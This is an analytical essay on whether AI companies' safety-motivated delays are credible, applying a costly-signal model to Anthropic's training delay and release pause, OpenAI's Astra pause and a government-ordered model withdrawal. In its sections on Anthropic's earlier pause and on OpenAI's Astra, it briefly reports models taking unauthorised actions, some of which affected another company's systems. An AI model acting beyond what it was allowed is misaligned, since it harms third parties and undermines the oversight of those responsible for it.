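Economists call an action a costly signal if it would be too expensive for someone who was only pretending. Let C be what a delay costs the company, P what it gains from looking careful, and S what it thinks the reduction in harm is worth. A company that doesn't care about harm has S = 0, so it delays only if P is greater than C. A company that does care delays if P + S is greater than C. The delay therefore distinguishes the two only when

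P < C < P + S.

Suppose delaying a product would cost a company $300 million and bring it $100 million in other benefits, and that a company sincerely concerned about safety would value the added safety at $250 million. The sincere company delays, because its total benefit of $350 million exceeds the cost. An insincere company counts only the $100 million, so it doesn't delay. Now suppose the data centre won't be ready for most of that period anyway. Delaying then adds only $50 million to the company's unavoidable losses, so both companies announce a delay. An outsider therefore needs to know what the company would have done without the safety concern, which is usually the hardest thing to find out.

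A safety explanation is more credible when the company states a condition for ending the delay, because the company can be caught breaking that condition. If it promises to release a model once its filters block 95% of dangerous requests, then releases it at 80%, the explanation becomes doubtful. The explanation is just as doubtful if the filters reach 99% and the model stays unavailable until a new data centre opens. But the condition helps only if someone outside the company can measure whether it has been met.

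The kind of admission also matters. When Google withdrew its image tool from Google Earth, it had to concede that its own protections had failed. "Our model is too powerful" is much more flattering. If half of companies with a real safety concern would say it, and 20% of companies without one would too, the statement has a likelihood ratio of 2.5 and raises the chance that harm was a reason from 20% to 38%. For Google's admission, similarly invented figures gave a ratio of 50 and a chance of 93%. The exact numbers may be wrong, but Google's admission is probably the stronger evidence.

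### Anthropic's two pauses

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) called for laws to slow AI development and described steps that Anthropic had already taken. Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models, its most capable ones, until it improved its misuse classifiers, the programs that detect and block dangerous requests.

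CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) merges the two steps. It treats the six weeks as a delay to a model's release, although the passage it quotes on the release pause gives no length. Neither step was a withdrawal, because no customer lost a model they already had.

| | Training delay | Release pause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What Anthropic gives up | Time on its next model | Sales from launches that slipped |
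| Condition for ending it | Anthropic is satisfied with its security and alignment work by January | Classifiers reach the standard Anthropic believes more capable models need |
| Who could check | Outside evaluators working inside the company | The same evaluators, and anyone who tests the filters after release |

The release pause is the more convincing of the two because Anthropic admitted a weakness in its own safeguards, saying its classifiers were "not yet at the standard" it wanted, and held back products it could have sold. Its condition for ending the pause would be stronger with a published score, because Anthropic currently both sets the standard and decides when it has met it.

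The training delay has a vaguer condition, and its effect on Anthropic is less certain. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the relevant passage on the forum LessWrong, where one reader asked whether the delay was "safety-washing". The reader suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and be about to use its time and computing power for later stages of training. If it would have left a four-week gap anyway, the safety decision delayed pretraining by only two weeks. Another reader replied that someone would blow the whistle on such a trick. That is possible, but an employee might not see a normal gap in the schedule as a scandal.

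The evaluators would be better placed to settle the question. According to CyberScoop, Anthropic has given three outside organisations, METR, SecureBio and Accenture, "employee-like access". METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, has already published an estimate, in the weeks before the essay, that Anthropic was improving its models at certain tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If METR could see the original training schedule and were free to describe it, outsiders would learn how much of the six weeks was a real sacrifice.

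Anthropic also moved staff, which is a sacrifice regardless of its training schedule. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that dozens of technical employees had moved to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and that more than 100 others were following from the teams that build its models. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, adds that the staff being moved included several of the most senior people working on capabilities. A company that wanted only good publicity could have got most of it from the delay alone.

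### Did the delay cost Anthropic anything?

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that Anthropic's shares still closed 15.9% higher that day, 11 days after they began trading. Anthropic had raised $81 billion by selling about 976 million shares at $83 each. Those shares alone gained $14.57 each, or about $14 billion in total.

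The market's reaction doesn't show that the delay was a publicity exercise. Anthropic made the decision before it could see that reaction, and investors had other news to consider, including weekend rumours that the company had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* cites a report by The Information that some Anthropic investors had previously wanted Amodei to talk less about AI's dangers. Those investors would have had little reason to object if warnings were known to raise the share price.

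Amodei's own theory weakens the signal more than the share price does. He argues that responsible practices attract recruits, and sometimes customers and good press, so other companies copy them. If he is right, P in the formula is large, and even a company indifferent to harm would adopt some of these practices. That would be good for safety, but the practices would be weaker evidence of a company's motives.

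In a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, about 5% to 7% of its length. Lifland (2026), who reports this result in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The effect is so small partly because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay.

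Anthropic's stated aim was to gain time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment. Six weeks of security work might achieve that even if dangerous capabilities arrive almost on schedule, so this estimate doesn't show that the benefit was trivial. A more serious criticism is that a delay that barely slows a company's progress may also do the company little harm. The estimate can't settle this because it doesn't measure lost sales or ground lost to rivals.

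According to the same model, Anthropic's less publicised measure would have a larger effect. As an experiment, the company will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research to improve later ones. Lifland estimates that keeping this rule throughout the period when AI is speeding up its own development would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. Amodei recommends that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which is longer than the one Anthropic has set for itself.

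### What the critics say

Some critics suspect a competitive motive. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) responds to an essay in which Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down. Karpf pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. A slowdown that applied to everyone could preserve its lead. This objection fits Amodei's proposals for new laws better than the training delay, which gives rivals six weeks to catch up.

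David Sacks, a technology investor who has advised President Trump on AI, asked in September why AI companies needed the government's permission to slow down (Bolt, 2026, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff*). Anthropic's November delay in training its next model is a partial answer, since the company acted without waiting for a law. After the delay, Sacks said that Anthropic's draft legislation would cover less powerful models than the essay implied, according to Semblen's digest of press coverage, *Anthropic delays training of next AI model*. If so, more of Anthropic's smaller competitors would have to comply.

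Others, including critics in the AI safety community, think Anthropic is doing too little, and by November these critics had become a problem for its reputation. Nolan describes a protest by more than 100 people outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading, and a statement days earlier from a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. This gave the company a reason to want to look careful that month. But the criticism is also consistent with Anthropic having sincerely changed its mind because the critics were right.

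Amodei replies that Anthropic has often given up revenue, or part of its lead, for its mission. Mowshowitz (2026) probably describes the record more fairly in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, saying that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when it hurts the company, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes is forced to act by circumstances. Axios notes that the company had once agreed to pause development if its models reached certain capabilities, but weakened that language in February. A fixed rule would have required Anthropic to pause even when it didn't want to, whereas in November it chose when to pause and for how long.

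Amodei also wrote that no safety or security incident had prompted the delay. His statement has some credibility because Anthropic had recently acknowledged a pause that did follow an incident, so it had less reason to disguise another. *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Mills and Sabin, 2026) reported the earlier pause on 1 September.

But Amodei's denial covers only incidents. According to Semblen, Anthropic said at about the same time that it had found a way to break a type of encryption based on problems thought too hard even for quantum computers, though it said the results had no practical consequences for today's security systems. Such a discovery is not an incident, but it could still give a company reason to guard its models more closely. Nothing public connects it to the training delay, though the denial would not rule out a connection.

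### OpenAI's delay of Astra

In summer 2026, OpenAI said it was pausing parts of its work on Astra, its latest model, but would eventually release it. Axios says this may be the first public example of a leading developer slowing work on a model specifically because of cyber concerns.

OpenAI's explanation was more embarrassing than Anthropic's in November. The pause came after OpenAI's models had taken unauthorised actions during testing, some of which affected another company's systems. Britain's AI Security Institute had also documented unsanctioned behaviour by models from both companies, so outsiders could confirm that there was a problem without relying on OpenAI. Few companies would invent a problem that made them look careless, so risk of harm was very probably a real reason for the pause.

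It is less clear how much OpenAI gave up. The company paused only some of the work, and "eventually" is not a condition anyone could test. By October, members of the public were using GPT-6 Astra to solve old ciphers, according to AFP. An outsider would need results from the same tests before and after the pause to judge whether OpenAI had fixed the problem or just waited for the criticism to pass.

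### When a government makes the decision

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. These were almost certainly Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a more capable version with fewer safeguards. Anthropic restored them on 1 July.

Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, examined the episode in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). An executive order that June had called for a "voluntary framework" under which the government could see top models up to 30 days before release, and had disclaimed any licensing requirement. Lawfare argues that the government now has a licensing system in practice, because it forced one company to withdraw its models and got another to limit a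 launch. The second company, OpenAI, restricted the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

Anthropic had released Fable 5 only three days before the withdrawal and had publicly expressed confidence in its safeguards. It would hardly have reversed itself so soon without the government's action, so that action was an actual reason for the withdrawal. Whether the underlying cause was related to safety depends on why officials acted.

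Government officials may have feared that foreign hackers would use the models. Export controls are suited to preventing that, and Anthropic itself had worried about the models' hacking skills in April. But the government also had a dispute with the company. *The Day After Mythos* recounts that the Defense Department had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, and that the National Security Agency was later reported to be preparing to use Mythos in offensive cyber operations. So officials might have wanted to put pressure on Anthropic, or to keep a useful weapon from other countries. Keeping the weapon from other countries is also a security motive, but it has little to do with whether the safeguards worked.

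OpenAI's GPT-5.6 also faced limits, which is some evidence against the idea that officials were only punishing Anthropic. But officials made a request of OpenAI and forced Anthropic to act. That difference could reflect the dispute, or just the fact that Anthropic's models were already in use. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework, which makes the two cases harder to compare.

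When a company and a government both cite safety, an outsider can ask four questions to work out whose decision it was:

- **Who could have ended it?** Anthropic can resume pretraining whenever it likes, but in June it could not restore its models without the government's agreement.
- **What had the company said before officials intervened?** A sudden reversal suggests pressure. A company that had already announced doubts may have welcomed the order, or even asked for it.
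- **Does the scope follow the law or the danger?** If a restriction covers only foreign users, or stops at a border as Italy's order on ChatGPT did, it probably came from a government. A company worried about a dangerous feature would be more likely to remove that feature everywhere.
- **What had changed when the product came back?** New safeguards would suggest that officials had objected to the old ones. An unchanged model would suggest that they had finished a review, or that the two sides had settled something else.

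Testers could answer the last question for Fable 5 only if they had saved its replies to a set of dangerous requests between 9 and 12 June and sent the same requests again after 1 July.

A request is harder to classify than an order. OpenAI could in principle have refused to limit GPT-5.6, so the decision was partly its own, but refusing an agency that can also issue orders is risky. The government's request was an actual reason if OpenAI would otherwise have released the model more widely on the same day. OpenAI's safety concerns were an actual reason only if it would have ignored the request without them. A journalist could ask the company what it would have done in each case, and ask the government to release the request.
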